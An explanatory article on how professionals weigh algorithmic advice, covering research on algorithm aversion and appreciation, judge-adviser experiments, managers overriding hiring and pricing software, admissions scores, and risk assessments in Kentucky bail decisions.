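# Algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion among professional decision-makers

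## What algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation mean and how they are measured

Professionals in many fields now see a computer's prediction or recommendation when they make decisions. A judge deciding on bail may see a risk score, a radiologist may see a suspicious patch outlined on a scan, and a hiring manager may see applicants ranked by a test. The professional usually makes the final decision. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to give such advice too little weight, and algorithm appreciation is the tendency to give advice more weight when it comes from an algorithm than from a person. Psychologists have found both, sometimes with the same task. They use "algorithm" broadly, for anything from a points tally on paper to an AI system.

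### Formulas against experts

The subject grew out of an uncomfortable finding about experts. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about two ways of predicting what a person will do. In clinical prediction an expert looks over the facts of a case and forms a judgment. In statistical prediction a fixed rule, such as an equation, combines the facts. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both on the same kind of case. In every one the formula did as well as the experts or better, according to Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. (Meehl had originally scored one study for the experts, on the strength of a statistical error.)

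The formulas were often crude. In the earliest comparison, from 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess predicted which Illinois prisoners would break parole by checking 21 facts about each man and counting the favourable ones. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that the tally was right 86% of the time when it predicted success, compared with 85% and 80% for two prison psychiatrists, and 51% of the time when it predicted failure, compared with 30% and 51%. The tally also covered every prisoner, while the psychiatrists left many cases undecided. Grove and Meehl's slightly different reading of the 1928 report puts the psychiatrists slightly ahead on successes and far behind on failures. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted students' grades after interviewing them. The counsellors also had personality and aptitude tests and an eight-page form.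 An equation that used only an aptitude score and the high school record was as accurate as the counsellors for women and more accurate for men.

Grove later collected 136 such studies. Grove and Meehl counted only differences large enough to matter in practice, roughly the gap between being right 50% and 60% of the time. By that standard, 64 studies favoured the formula, 8 favoured the experts and 64 found them about equal. The full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), estimated the formulas' average advantage at about 10%. Between 6% and 16% of the studies clearly favoured the experts, depending on the method of calculation. The formulas' advantage held regardless of the experts' experience, and the experts did relatively worse when the evidence included interviews.

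Recht argues that the result follows almost automatically from how researchers score predictions. Suppose 100 parole applicants look identical on every recorded fact, and 70 of them will stay out of trouble. If the score is the share of correct yes-or-no predictions, the best single policy is to predict success for all 100 and be right 70 times. An expert can beat that only by knowing something outside the record that picks out the other 30. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has a broken leg this Friday. Meehl accepted that experts notice such facts and that formulas leave them out, but replied that one can still count how often the experts' hunches are right. In most of the 136 studies, the experts did have information that the formula lacked, and they still seldom predicted more accurately.

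Recht stresses that the finding is limited to questions with a few possible answers and machine-readable facts, and to performance averaged over many cases. Meehl thought expert judgment was indispensable for open-ended questions.

Within those limits, the evidence was about as consistent as it gets in social science, but experts mostly carried on as before. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) cites a survey published in 2009 in which only 31% of 183 clinical psychologists used algorithms for clinical predictions. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) notes that human judgment is still central to most high-stakes prediction. Low use does not prove that experts dislike algorithms, though. A psychologist may have no suitable formula, or may be just as unwilling to take advice from a colleague. Researchers needed sharper definitions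 and experiments to tell these explanations apart.

### Aversion, discounting, bias and trust

The term "algorithm aversion" has two meanings. People are averse by an accuracy standard if they give an algorithm's advice less weight than its accuracy warrants, and averse by a comparison standard if they give it less weight than they would give the same advice from a human. A doctor who ignores advice from both colleagues and computers is averse by the first standard but not the second. Algorithm appreciation is defined only by comparison, so a person can show appreciation and still give the algorithm's advice too little weight for its accuracy.

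Preferring a human looks like a clear mistake only when the algorithm does better. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, point out that writers use "algorithm aversion" to describe rejecting an algorithm that does better than humans, rejecting one without knowing which does better, and even rejecting one that does worse.

The doctor who ignores advice from both people and algorithms shows advice discounting, the general habit of giving advice too little weight relative to one's own judgment. This habit is old, well documented and not specific to computers. Any experiment that only tests whether people prefer their own view to an algorithm's can't distinguish advice discounting from algorithm aversion.

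Automation bias is an error in the opposite direction, in which people follow a wrong automated recommendation or miss a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a clinician might accept a mistaken diagnosis from a decision-support system (software that offers predictions or recommendations that a person can accept or reject) or overlook a tumour because the software did not mark it. Appreciation can lead to automation bias, but when the algorithm is good, giving its advice more weight mostly makes people more accurate.

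Trust is what people feel or say about a source, and questionnaires measure it. Reliance is what people do with the source's advice, so to measure it an experimenter has to watch them change an estimate, place a bet or make a decision. People's trust in a source may not match their reliance on it, as happened in the best-known experiments on algorithm aversion.

### The judge-adviser experiment

The standard way to measure reliance on a numerical scale is the judge-adviser experiment. (The "judge" is simply whoever has to decide; no court is involved.) A participant makes a first estimate of some quantity, then sees an estimate from an adviser, then gives a final estimate, often with a prize for accuracy. The measure is weight on advice:

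**weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)**

Say a participant looks at a photograph of a man and guesses that he weighs 143 pounds. The advice is 163 pounds, and the participant settles on 152. The participant has moved 9 of a possible 20 pounds, so the weight on advice is 9/20, or 0.45. Staying at 143 would score 0, and adopting 163 would score 1.

The measure is undefined when the first estimate already equals the advice. A few people move away from the advice or overshoot it, and researchers usually reset their scores to 0 or 1, respectively. Averages can also mislead, because a mean of 0.45 might come from people who all move almost halfway or from a mix of people who ignore the advice and people who adopt it fully. The design's great strength is that experimenters can show everyone the same number and change only its label, so any effect of the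 label on the average can't be due to the accuracy of the advice.

How much weight should people give? Suppose the participant's own estimate and the adviser's are both unbiased, meaning that neither runs systematically high or low, and that their errors are independent. Write V(own) and V(adviser) for the variances of those errors, variance being the average squared error. A participant who puts weight w on the advice ends up with an estimate whose error variance is

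(1 − w)² × V(own) + w² × V(adviser).

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight that makes this as small as possible:

**w\* = V(own) / (V(own) + V(adviser))**

When the participant's estimate and the advice are equally accurate, w\* is 0.5, so the participant should average them. But people usually move only 30 to 35% of the way towards advice, according to research summarised in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019).

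Giving advice a weight of only 0.30 loses little accuracy when the adviser and the participant are equally good. Averaging their estimates halves the error variance of a single guess, and a weight of 0.30 still cuts it to 58% of what it was. The loss grows quickly as the adviser gets better. If the adviser's typical error is half the participant's, with error variances of 1 and 4, the best weight is 0.8, which leaves an error variance of 0.8. A participant who stays at 0.30 is left with 2.05, about twice the variance from simply copying the adviser.

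The assumption of independent errors is the least secure one when a professional is advised by software, because both may work from the same file and make some of the same mistakes. Shared errors further increase the optimal weight on a better adviser. In the example above, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors is enough to raise w\* to 1, so the participant's own estimate adds nothing. Private knowledge, such as news of a broken leg, lowers the optimal weight. People seldom know any of these variances and have to guess how accurate they and their adviser are.

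### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion*, the paper that gave the phenomenon its name, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) used a coarser measure than weight on advice. They had people choose whether a human's forecasts or a statistical model's would determine their pay.

They ran five studies with about 2,400 people, some in a university laboratory and some online. In three of the studies, participants played an admissions officer and used details from real business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. In the other two, they ranked American states by the number of departing airline passengers. The model used the same information that participants saw. In four of the five studies, the researchers first assigned participants at random to one of four groups. One group saw the model's forecasts and the true answers, another saw a human's forecasts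 (usually their own) and the true answers, a third saw both sets of forecasts with the answers, and a control group skipped this stage. Participants then chose whose forecasts to use. In the first study, for example, they chose either their own or the model's for all ten forecasts, and would earn a dollar for each one that fell within five percentiles of the truth.

The model was more accurate throughout. Human forecasters made 15 to 29% more error than the model in forecasts about the students and 90 to 97% more in those about airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Among those who saw both forecasters, 83% had seen the model do better overall, and they too were less likely to choose it. In the smaller airline study, the drop among people who had seen the model do better was too small to rule out chance, but it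 was clear in a larger repeat. Seeing the human's larger errors did not significantly reduce the tendency to choose the human.

Confidence ratings followed the same pattern. In the first study, people who had not seen the model perform rated their confidence in it at about 3.1 out of 5, and people who had seen it at about 2.6. Confidence in the human forecasts barely changed. Across the studies, participants who had watched the model were on the whole about equally confident in model and human, yet most still staked their money on the human. People who said they trusted the two equally did not choose them equally often, so stated trust did not match reliance. Participants generally chose the model only when they were more confident in it than in the human.

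Part of the explanation may be that people expect too much of the model. In the larger airline study, control participants expected it to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it did so for only 6. Disappointment at imperfection cannot fully explain the result, though, because participants expected people to be even less perfect than the model. Even among those who thought the model more likely than themselves to get a forecast exactly right, 55% of those who had seen it perform and make errors chose it, compared with 63% of those who had not seen it perform.

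Dietvorst and colleagues presume that people would keep using a model despite its mistakes if it outperformed humans by a large enough margin. A model with about half the error of a human was not good enough, and they did not test a much better one.

### A little control

The follow-up experiments tested whether people would use a model more often if they could change its forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues asked 288 people in a laboratory to predict high school students' percentiles on a mathematics test, and told them that the available model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose to use them. The share was 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could completely overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

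The amount of control hardly mattered, as long as people had some. In a second experiment, with 816 people online, 47% chose the model when they could not adjust its forecasts. The figure was 71% when they could adjust them by up to 10 points, 71% at 5 points and 68% at 2 points. On average, people adjusted the forecasts by less than the limit, moving them by 5 points when allowed 10 and by 1.3 when allowed 2. They apparently wanted some say in the outcome, even if it was small.

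In both of those experiments, people chose before they had used the model. A third, with 818 people, tested whether people stayed willing to use the model after trying it. Participants made ten forecasts with the model's help, learned how far off they had been, and then picked a method for ten more. More than 80% in every group chose to keep using the model in some form. Of those who had been free to adjust its forecasts in the first round, 30% chose to use them unadjusted in the second, compared with 12% of those who had not been allowed to adjust them. In the second round, people who chose to adjust by up to 10 points erred by 17.9 percentiles on average, about the same as those who left the model's forecasts alone (18.2). Those who chose to adjust without limit erred by 20.3, and those who relied on themselves by 24.5. Because people picked their own method, the groups may have differed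 in other ways, but the order is what one would expect if relying less on the model reduces accuracy.

In a further experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some people the forecasts of a past participant instead of the model's, and described both as off by 17.5 percentiles. Letting people adjust the forecasts by up to 5 points raised the share who accepted the human's from 21% to 41%, and the share who accepted the model's from 46% to 69%. The gains are about the same size, so permission to adjust seems to reduce reluctance to take anyone's advice, not just an algorithm's. When the forecasts could not be adjusted, more than twice as many people accepted the model's as the human's, which counts as algorithm appreciation by the comparison standard, although the paper is about overcoming aversion.

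### The same advice under two labels

Logg and colleagues tested for that effect directly. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw the advice "163 pounds" (he weighed 164), and guessed again. Half read that the advice was the average estimate of earlier participants, and half read that an algorithm had calculated it from such estimates. Both descriptions were true, since averaging many guesses is a simple algorithm. The average weight on advice was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human one.

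Participants also gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people in tasks where one might expect them to dismiss an algorithm. The weights were 0.37 and 0.21 when they forecast the chart positions of pop songs, and 0.38 and 0.26 when they predicted how attractive a stranger would find a potential date. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers, mostly recruited through a judgment and decision-making mailing list, to predict the result of the dating experiment, with a cash prize for accuracy. On average, the researchers predicted aversion. In another version of the weight-guessing task, participants could choose their adviser before seeing any advice, and 75% chose the algorithm over another participant.

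In a further experiment, participants gave an algorithm more weight than a person, which is appreciation by comparison, but far less weight than accuracy required, which is aversion. They learned that the human advice came from one randomly chosen person and the algorithm's from the estimates of 314 people. They gave the person a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm 0.34. By the formula for w\*, the right weights were 0.5 for the person and, if the 314 estimates err independently, 314/315 (almost 1) for the algorithm. Participants' weights were therefore too low by 0.26 for the person and 0.66 for the algorithm.

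Logg and colleagues also ran an experiment using the airline task from the earlier work, whose findings appear to conflict with theirs. Before making or seeing any forecasts, 403 people chose whose estimate would decide their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm's, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. Participants were equally confident in the algorithm in both cases, but they had more confidence in themselves than in another participant.

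The finding that people avoid algorithms is compatible with the finding that people prefer them, because the experiments differed in two ways: what the algorithm was compared with and when reliance was measured. The label experiments compare an algorithm with another adviser, which removes the effect of people's attachment to their own opinions. Most of the 2015 studies compared the algorithm with the participant's own judgment, so that attachment counted against it. Logg and colleagues measured reliance before participants had any feedback on accuracy, whereas the drop that Dietvorst and colleagues reported came after people had watched the model make mistakes. Before seeing those mistakes, Dietvorst and colleagues' participants either leaned towards the model or were evenly split, much as in the later work.

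Of the two, timing explains more of the 2015 result. In one of those five studies, participants chose between the model and another person, and seeing the model err still made them less willing to bet on it. But they were more willing to bet on the model than participants who chose between it and their own forecasts, the same pattern as in the 88% and 66% figures.

Both conditions work against reliance on the system when a professional uses it every day, because the alternative is the professional's own judgment and the professional sees the system's mistakes wherever results come back. Nearly all the participants so far were students or online workers with a few dollars at stake and no career in the subject, so their behaviour is at best a baseline. When Logg and colleagues tested national security professionals, those professionals gave little weight to advice from any source. Feedback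 is also patchy in real work. A geopolitical forecast may take years to prove right or wrong, and a manager who turns an applicant down never learns how that person would have done.

### Four possible outcomes

Weight on advice suits estimates on a scale, but many professional decisions are closer to yes or no, such as whether to release or detain, biopsy or leave alone, or hire or reject. In these cases, the person either follows the recommendation or overrides it, which means deciding against it with the authority to do so. Since the recommendation may be right or wrong, there are four possible outcomes.

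| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct reliance | Under-reliance, from algorithm aversion or general advice discounting |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance, or automation bias | Correct override |

Calibrated reliance means following advice when it is likely to be right and rejecting it when it is likely to be wrong. The rate of agreement alone doesn't show whether reliance is calibrated, because calibration also depends on which advice a person rejects. Suppose the advice is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. Someone who always follows it gets 80 right. Someone who overrides it in 20% of cases gets all 100 right if those are the 20 in which the advice was wrong. If the person picks the 20 at random, about 16 overrides reject good advice and 4 correct bad advice, so about 68 decisions are right. If all 20 overrides reject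 good advice, 60 decisions are right.

A study that reports only how often professionals agreed with an algorithm therefore cannot show whether they relied on it too much or too little. Showing this requires the true answer for each case, or at least a way to estimate how the decisions would have turned out. Attributing under-reliance to algorithm aversion also requires a comparison with the same advice from a human.

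## Managers and admissions officers who may overrule a score

Suppose a manager hires an applicant who scored badly on a test, or cuts a price that the firm's software would have left unchanged. The firm's records would look the same whether the manager had information the software lacked (private knowledge), wanted something other than what the software was built to predict or maximise (a different goal), or was wrong (error).

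Those records also seldom show how the rejected option would have turned out. Researchers have dealt with this by comparing managers who override scores often with those who seldom do and, more convincingly, by cancelling some overrides at random.

### Hiring against a test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Turnover was a constant problem, with the median recruit staying for 99 days, the first several weeks of them in paid training. Applicants filled in an online questionnaire about their skills and personality, and an algorithm turned the answers into a green, yellow or red rating. About half the applicants were rated green and a fifth red. The firms encouraged hiring managers to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred.

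The test was useful. As the firms introduced it at one location after another, new recruits began to stay about 25% longer. The researchers then asked whether managers who went against the test knew better. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone and passed over a better-rated applicant from the same pool, and scaled the count by the highest number possible:

**exception rate = exceptions made / most exceptions possible**

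If a manager has five green, three yellow and two red applicants and hires two greens and a yellow, choosing the yellow over the three remaining greens counts as three exceptions. The worst possible choice, both reds and a yellow, would have produced 19 exceptions, so the exception rate is 3/19, or 16%. The average in the data was 22%.

Managers who made more exceptions ended up with worse recruits, the opposite of what we would expect if they made exceptions only when they had private knowledge. A manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation above the average (roughly 10 percentage points) hired people whose stays were 6 to 7% shorter, even in comparisons between managers at the same location. The test also helped less where managers often overruled it. It lengthened stays by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at locations where the rate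 was one standard deviation higher.

Hoffman and colleagues also tested whether managers were accepting shorter stays in return for faster workers. In the firms that recorded output per hour, recruits of managers who made many exceptions were no more productive. To see how passed-over applicants might have done, the researchers followed those whom a manager had rejected one month and hired later. Greens who had been passed over for a red stayed 14% longer than the red did, and yellows stayed 12% longer. Greens who had been passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer than the yellow did, a difference too small to be sure of.

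The most likely reason for many of the exceptions is therefore error, or favouritism that doesn't benefit the firm. The main comparison is between managers rather than individual decisions, so it doesn't show that every exception was a mistake. The data also don't record job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green applicant had declined would appear to have ignored the test. However, the result held in pools with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, where this is less likely. These managers also did not usually supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. A manager's impressions may be more useful in skilled work.

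### Old habits at Zara

The reasons for overrides are easier to trace at the Spanish fashion chain Zara, which sells off unsold clothes at the end of each season. One manager per country sets the markdowns. Caro and Gallien (2011) helped to build a system that forecast demand and recommended prices. In a controlled trial in Belgium and Ireland in 2008, it raised clearance revenue by about 6%. Zara then introduced the system elsewhere. Since managers' bonuses depended on revenue, the company expected them to follow the recommendations.

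Managers setting sale prices for Zara often overruled the system's recommendations. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) reports that during the winter 2010 sales, managers accepted the recommended price 61% of the time in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46% of the time in franchise countries. Many overrides were price cuts that the system had not recommended. The median recommended markdown was zero, while the median markdown managers chose was 20%.

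Before Zara introduced the pricing system, managers cut a price when stock looked likely to outlast the sale, or when they wanted to merge two price groups to have fewer prices to set. They still did both afterwards. The chance of an override rose by about one percentage point for each extra week that an item's stock was likely to last. Leaving some stock unsold can bring in more revenue overall, but managers can see the unsold stock but not the revenue lost by clearing it too cheaply. When there were more prices to set, managers of Zara's own stores overrode the system more, and franchise managers slightly less.

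In 2011 Zara began showing managers the revenue measure that the system was maximising, which made no detectable difference to how often they followed the system's recommendations. In 2012 it added each manager's own figure from the same week a year earlier. Franchise managers' compliance then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to that of managers of Zara's own stores. It rose by 15 points among the least compliant quarter of franchise managers and fell by 5 among the most compliant quarter. Some of that convergence would be expected anyway, since unusually low or high figures tend to move back towards the average. Revenue improved over the same years, but Zara changed the screens everywhere at once, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from fewer overrides.

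### Cancelling overrides at random

A car parts retailer used software to flag slow-selling products for removal from particular stores, but the buyers who chose the stock rejected more than half of its suggestions. To find out whether they did so out of pride or because they had information the software lacked, the company ran a 12-month experiment on more than 30,000 products. It carried out the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others, chosen at random. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports that the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

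Within that average, the buyers' overrides for parts new to the market raised profitability by more than 23%, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). A new part has no sales history for software to learn from. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually gets parts through a dealership, which gets them from the manufacturer, so the manufacturer is the first to learn which parts are failing. Buyers talk to manufacturers all the time. They lost money overall because most of the stock was older parts, for which the software had plenty of history and the buyers had little to add.

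Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, tried to predict which overrides would be good. Its algorithm sets prices by default, and category managers, who specialise in lines such as men's outdoor sportswear, can lower them. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments in which the company blocked some of these cuts at random without telling the managers.

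The first experiment covered only the less promising half of the overrides, judged by the forecast difference in profit margin between the manager's price and the algorithm's. Blocking them for 15 days raised prices by 30%, cut sales by 65% and increased profit by 237%. The profit increase was so large partly because some of these goods had been losing money at the managers' prices. The second experiment blocked all overrides in eight countries for 13 days. Among the goods affected, prices rose by 14% and revenue fell by 38%, but profit did not change detectably. When Huelden and colleagues split the overrides by the same forecast, they found that blocking the more promising half reduced profit, so those overrides had been increasing profit.

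Managers at Zalando follow fashion closely and may notice a trend before it shows up in sales data. But they set one discount for all countries, while the algorithm can set a different one for each, so managers could apply real knowledge too crudely. They may also accept a loss now to clear stock before the season ends and avoid a bigger loss later. The two-week experiments were too short to capture that benefit.

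Field data from another large retailer show a similar pattern. According to the summary *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, managers there improved on forecasts when historical data were scarce or conditions uncertain, and did harm when they were under pressure from stakeholders or had the wrong incentives. In the terms used above, the first case is private knowledge and the second is a different goal.

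### Does better AI make people try less?

Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that responding to excessive overrides with better software can backfire, because people who expect good advice stop checking it. The argument rests on a simple model. Suppose a correct decision on a job application is worth ten times the effort of checking the application, and checking always reveals the right answer. A recruiter will then check whenever the advice has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If the chance is 30%, the recruiter checks and decides correctly. If it is 8%, the recruiter accepts the advice and gets 8% of such decisions wrong, so the better advice leads to worse decisions.

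To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 applications each for a software job, purely on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey whose participants had taken a maths test, so there was a correct answer even for applicants whom a recruiter turned down. Recruiters received advice from one of three AI systems, or none, and knew how accurate their system was. They practised on 12 applications with feedback, then judged 32 without it, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. These are the approximate results for the 162 who passed an attention check, adjusted for differences between recruiters:

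| Advice | Followed the advice | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 |
| AI that is right 75% of the time | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| AI that is right 85% of the time | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| AI that is almost always right | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the 85% system followed it more often than those with the 75% system and spent much less time on each application. It is doubtful whether they also made worse decisions. The one-point gap in correct decisions could easily be due to chance. On a second measure, which combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence on a ten-point scale, the group with the weaker system did better by about 0.2 points. A gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in 20.

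There is also little sign that good advice made recruiters less attentive. Recruiters with the 85% system spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, while those with the weaker system took ten seconds longer. Recruiters with the 85% system would have gained about 11 points by copying every recommendation, so on balance they relied on it too little. The model does not capture this because it assumes that checking always works, whereas recruiters working alone were right only 72% of the time. Recruiters rejected even the near-perfect system's advice in about 15% of cases, and that system helped experienced recruiters less than inexperienced ones.

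Recruiters also appear to be poor at predicting how well newer AI tools will work for them. Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 real applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test. Contrary to professional recruiters' forecasts, AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work, and 17% more people still in the job after 30 days. The AI did not recommend anyone, so the recruiters had no advice to overrule, but they were willing to rely on its interviews when hiring.

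### Two scores for the same applicant

All the studies so far that measured overrides had some yardstick of success, such as profit or length of stay. University admissions have no agreed yardstick, because a selective university has several aims at once in assembling a whole class. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) therefore asked the narrower question of whether an officer would have decided differently about the same applicant after seeing a different score.

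One study took place at a highly selective American university during its 2021–22 admissions round. The university had stopped requiring standardised tests, applications were rising, and admissions officers needed help deciding where to focus. An algorithm trained on past decisions estimated each applicant's chance of admission and showed officers the result as a score from 1 to 10. The score did not automatically admit or reject anyone, but officers could use it to decide which files to read first or to spot applicants they might have missed.

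Deliberately giving some applicants a worse score would have been unethical, so the researchers relied on the fact that two models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about individuals. They built two models in the same way, but trained one on a single year of past applications and the other on two years. The models were almost equally good at telling admitted applicants from rejected ones, but gave different scores to 14,305 of the 19,545 applicants (73%). The average difference across all applicants was about one and a half points. For each applicant, the officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random, and did not know which model had produced it.

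Among applicants on whom the models disagreed, the researchers could then estimate what they call algorithmic sensitivity:

**algorithmic sensitivity = admission rate when officers see the higher score − admission rate when they see the lower score**

The university admitted about 4.4% of these applicants when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference, 0.42 percentage points, is small enough to be due to chance. It also did not grow steadily with the gap between the scores, as one would expect if officers were relying on them. When the models' scores were several points apart, showing the higher one sometimes went with more admissions and sometimes with fewer. The researchers found no clear effect among applicants with a 9 or 10 from at least one model, or in any demographic group they checked.

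Lee and colleagues conclude that the data rule out an effect of more than about one percentage point, which excludes anything close to automatic deference. One point is small in absolute terms, but it would raise a 4% chance of admission by a quarter, and the experiment can't exclude an effect of that size.

Applicants with higher scores got in more often, but that alone does not show that officers used the scores. The models had learned to predict the university's own decisions, so their scores would have matched those decisions fairly well even if nobody had looked at them. An officer who ignored the score was not necessarily making a mistake, because it was an estimate of what colleagues would have decided in earlier years, made without the recommendation letters and school reports that officers had.

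The officers may have given the score little weight, or they may have given it considerable weight but treated a 6 and a 7 as much the same. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, which imply different effects if the university put more emphasis on the score. Lee and colleagues suspect the officers' experience and real discretion mattered, as did their view of the score as a rough guide to where to look rather than a recommendation. They did not vary any of those conditions, so their result may not carry over to a workplace where staff have to justify each departure from the software.

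## Judges given risk scores for bail and sentencing

American judges who set bail have a narrower task than admissions officers, because in principle they only have to ask whether a defendant would miss court or commit a crime before the trial. After an arrest, the judge decides whether the defendant can go home until then, and on what terms. The judge may accept a promise to return, add conditions such as a curfew, or demand money as security (money bail). Defendants who can't pay stay in jail, although no court has convicted them. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) reports that nearly five million jailed defendants a year go through such hearings, which last two to five minutes.

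By 2022, eleven states and 228 counties in other states were giving judges statistical risk assessments. Reformers hoped that better predictions would let judges free more people without increasing crime. Judges still made the final decision, so the effect of the assessments depended on how judges used them.

### Scores and recommendations

A risk score ranks defendants by their predicted chance of missing court or committing a new crime. A recommendation is advice about what to do, such as releasing the defendant without money bail. Judges often receive the two together, and people tend to call both "the algorithm".

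Kentucky's scoring form, which the state used from March 2011 to mid-2013, makes the difference clear. A court officer answered twelve yes-or-no questions about the defendant and added up the points, which McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, lists in full:

| Fact about the defendant | Points |
|---|---|
| New charge while another case is pending | 7 |
| Past conviction for felony escape | 3 |
| No verified local address for the past 12 months | 2 |
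| Active warrant for missing court, or a past failure to appear on a felony or misdemeanour charge | 2 |
| Past misdemeanour conviction | 2 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 |
| No verified means of support | 1 |
| Current charge is a serious felony (Class A, B or C) | 1 |
| Past failure to appear on a criminal traffic charge | 1 |
| Past felony conviction | 1 |
| Past conviction for a violent crime | 1 |
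| On probation or parole for a felony | 1 |

A total of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Judges heard only the risk level. A defendant with a pending case, a misdemeanour record, a drug history and no verified address would score 13 and count as moderate, the same as someone who scored 6. Having no verified income would add one point and make the same defendant high risk.

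The points rank defendants by risk, but they don't determine how much risk to accept to keep someone out of jail. Kentucky's legislature made that choice in June 2011, when it recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The recommendation covered about 90% of cases, whereas judges had been granting such release in only 32%. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calculates that a recommendation in line with the judges' existing practice would have covered only scores below 4, instead of below 14, with no change to the predictions.

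Places that use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a similar points system found in more than 40 counties, make the same kind of choice. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) reports that judges, prosecutors and public defenders there decide together which recommendation goes with which scores, reflecting local policy goals and resources. A judge who overrides a recommendation may therefore fully accept the prediction but disagree with the chosen cut-off.

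### A natural experiment in Kentucky

Kentucky's reform let Albright test whether a recommendation affects judges' decisions when they already have the prediction. Before June 2011, a court officer phoned a judge within 24 hours of an arrested person's arrival at the jail, described the case and could mention the risk level. The judge decided within a few minutes. After the reform, the officer also passed on the recommendation for low- and moderate-risk defendants. High-risk defendants got no recommendation before or after the reform. The scoring did not change, and a judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

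Albright's data cover about 131,000 cases. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, release without money bail, which Albright calls lenient bail, rose by about 15 percentage points from a baseline of 31%, relative to the trend among high-risk defendants. The recommendation may not explain the whole increase, because the new law also required judges to consider the risk level. Doing so had been optional, so some judges may have been hearing the prediction regularly for the first time.

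To isolate the effect of the recommendation, Albright compared defendants close to the cut-off, where a score of 13 brought a recommendation and a score of 14 did not. After the reform, lenient bail was 12.7 percentage points more common just below the cut-off than just above it. Some of that gap would have existed anyway, because judges heard "moderate" for defendants just below the cut-off and "high" for those just above it, and because those just above it were more likely to have a felony conviction. The gap was 6.5 points before the reform, so the recommendation seems to have added 6.2.

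That figure is still slightly too high if judges did not always hear the risk level before the reform. Albright estimated how often they did from the other cut-off on the scale, between low and moderate, where the recommendation was the same on both sides. Crossing that line changed the rate of lenient bail by 7.9 points before the reform and 9.9 after it. If the label had the same effect whenever judges heard it, they must have been hearing it in about 80% of cases beforehand (7.9/9.9). The corrected estimate is then

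**effect of the recommendation = 6.2 − 0.2 × effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high"**

The effect of the label is between 0 and 8.1 percentage points, so the effect of the recommendation is between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Among defendants with a score of 14, 16% received lenient bail. Relative to that rate, the recommendation increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40%.

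The estimate uses less than three months of data from before the reform, so the earlier gap is measured imprecisely. A cruder check gives the estimate some support. In about 7% of cases, the defendant faced a misdemeanour charge and had a score of zero. Any judge could see without the label that these defendants were low risk, yet the share given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

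### Cover for a visible mistake

If recommendations worked only by informing judges about risk, this one should have changed very little. Albright's explanation is that following a recommendation gives judges cover, meaning protection from blame. Bail judges particularly need it because everyone can trace a crime to the decision to free the person who committed it, but nobody finds out when a judge jails someone who would have stayed out of trouble.

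Albright's model of the decision has four parts. Let p be the chance that a freed defendant misses court or commits a crime, and M the cost to the judge of the blame that follows. Let q be the chance that a defendant given money bail ends up in jail, and D the cost to the judge of having jailed someone. The judge grants lenient bail when

**p × M < q × D**

Suppose that D is 1, q is one half and M is 10. The judge will free only defendants whose chance of misconduct is below 5%. If a recommendation moves half the blame to the legislature, M falls to 5 and the threshold rises to 10%, so the judge becomes more lenient even though they think each defendant is as dangerous as before.

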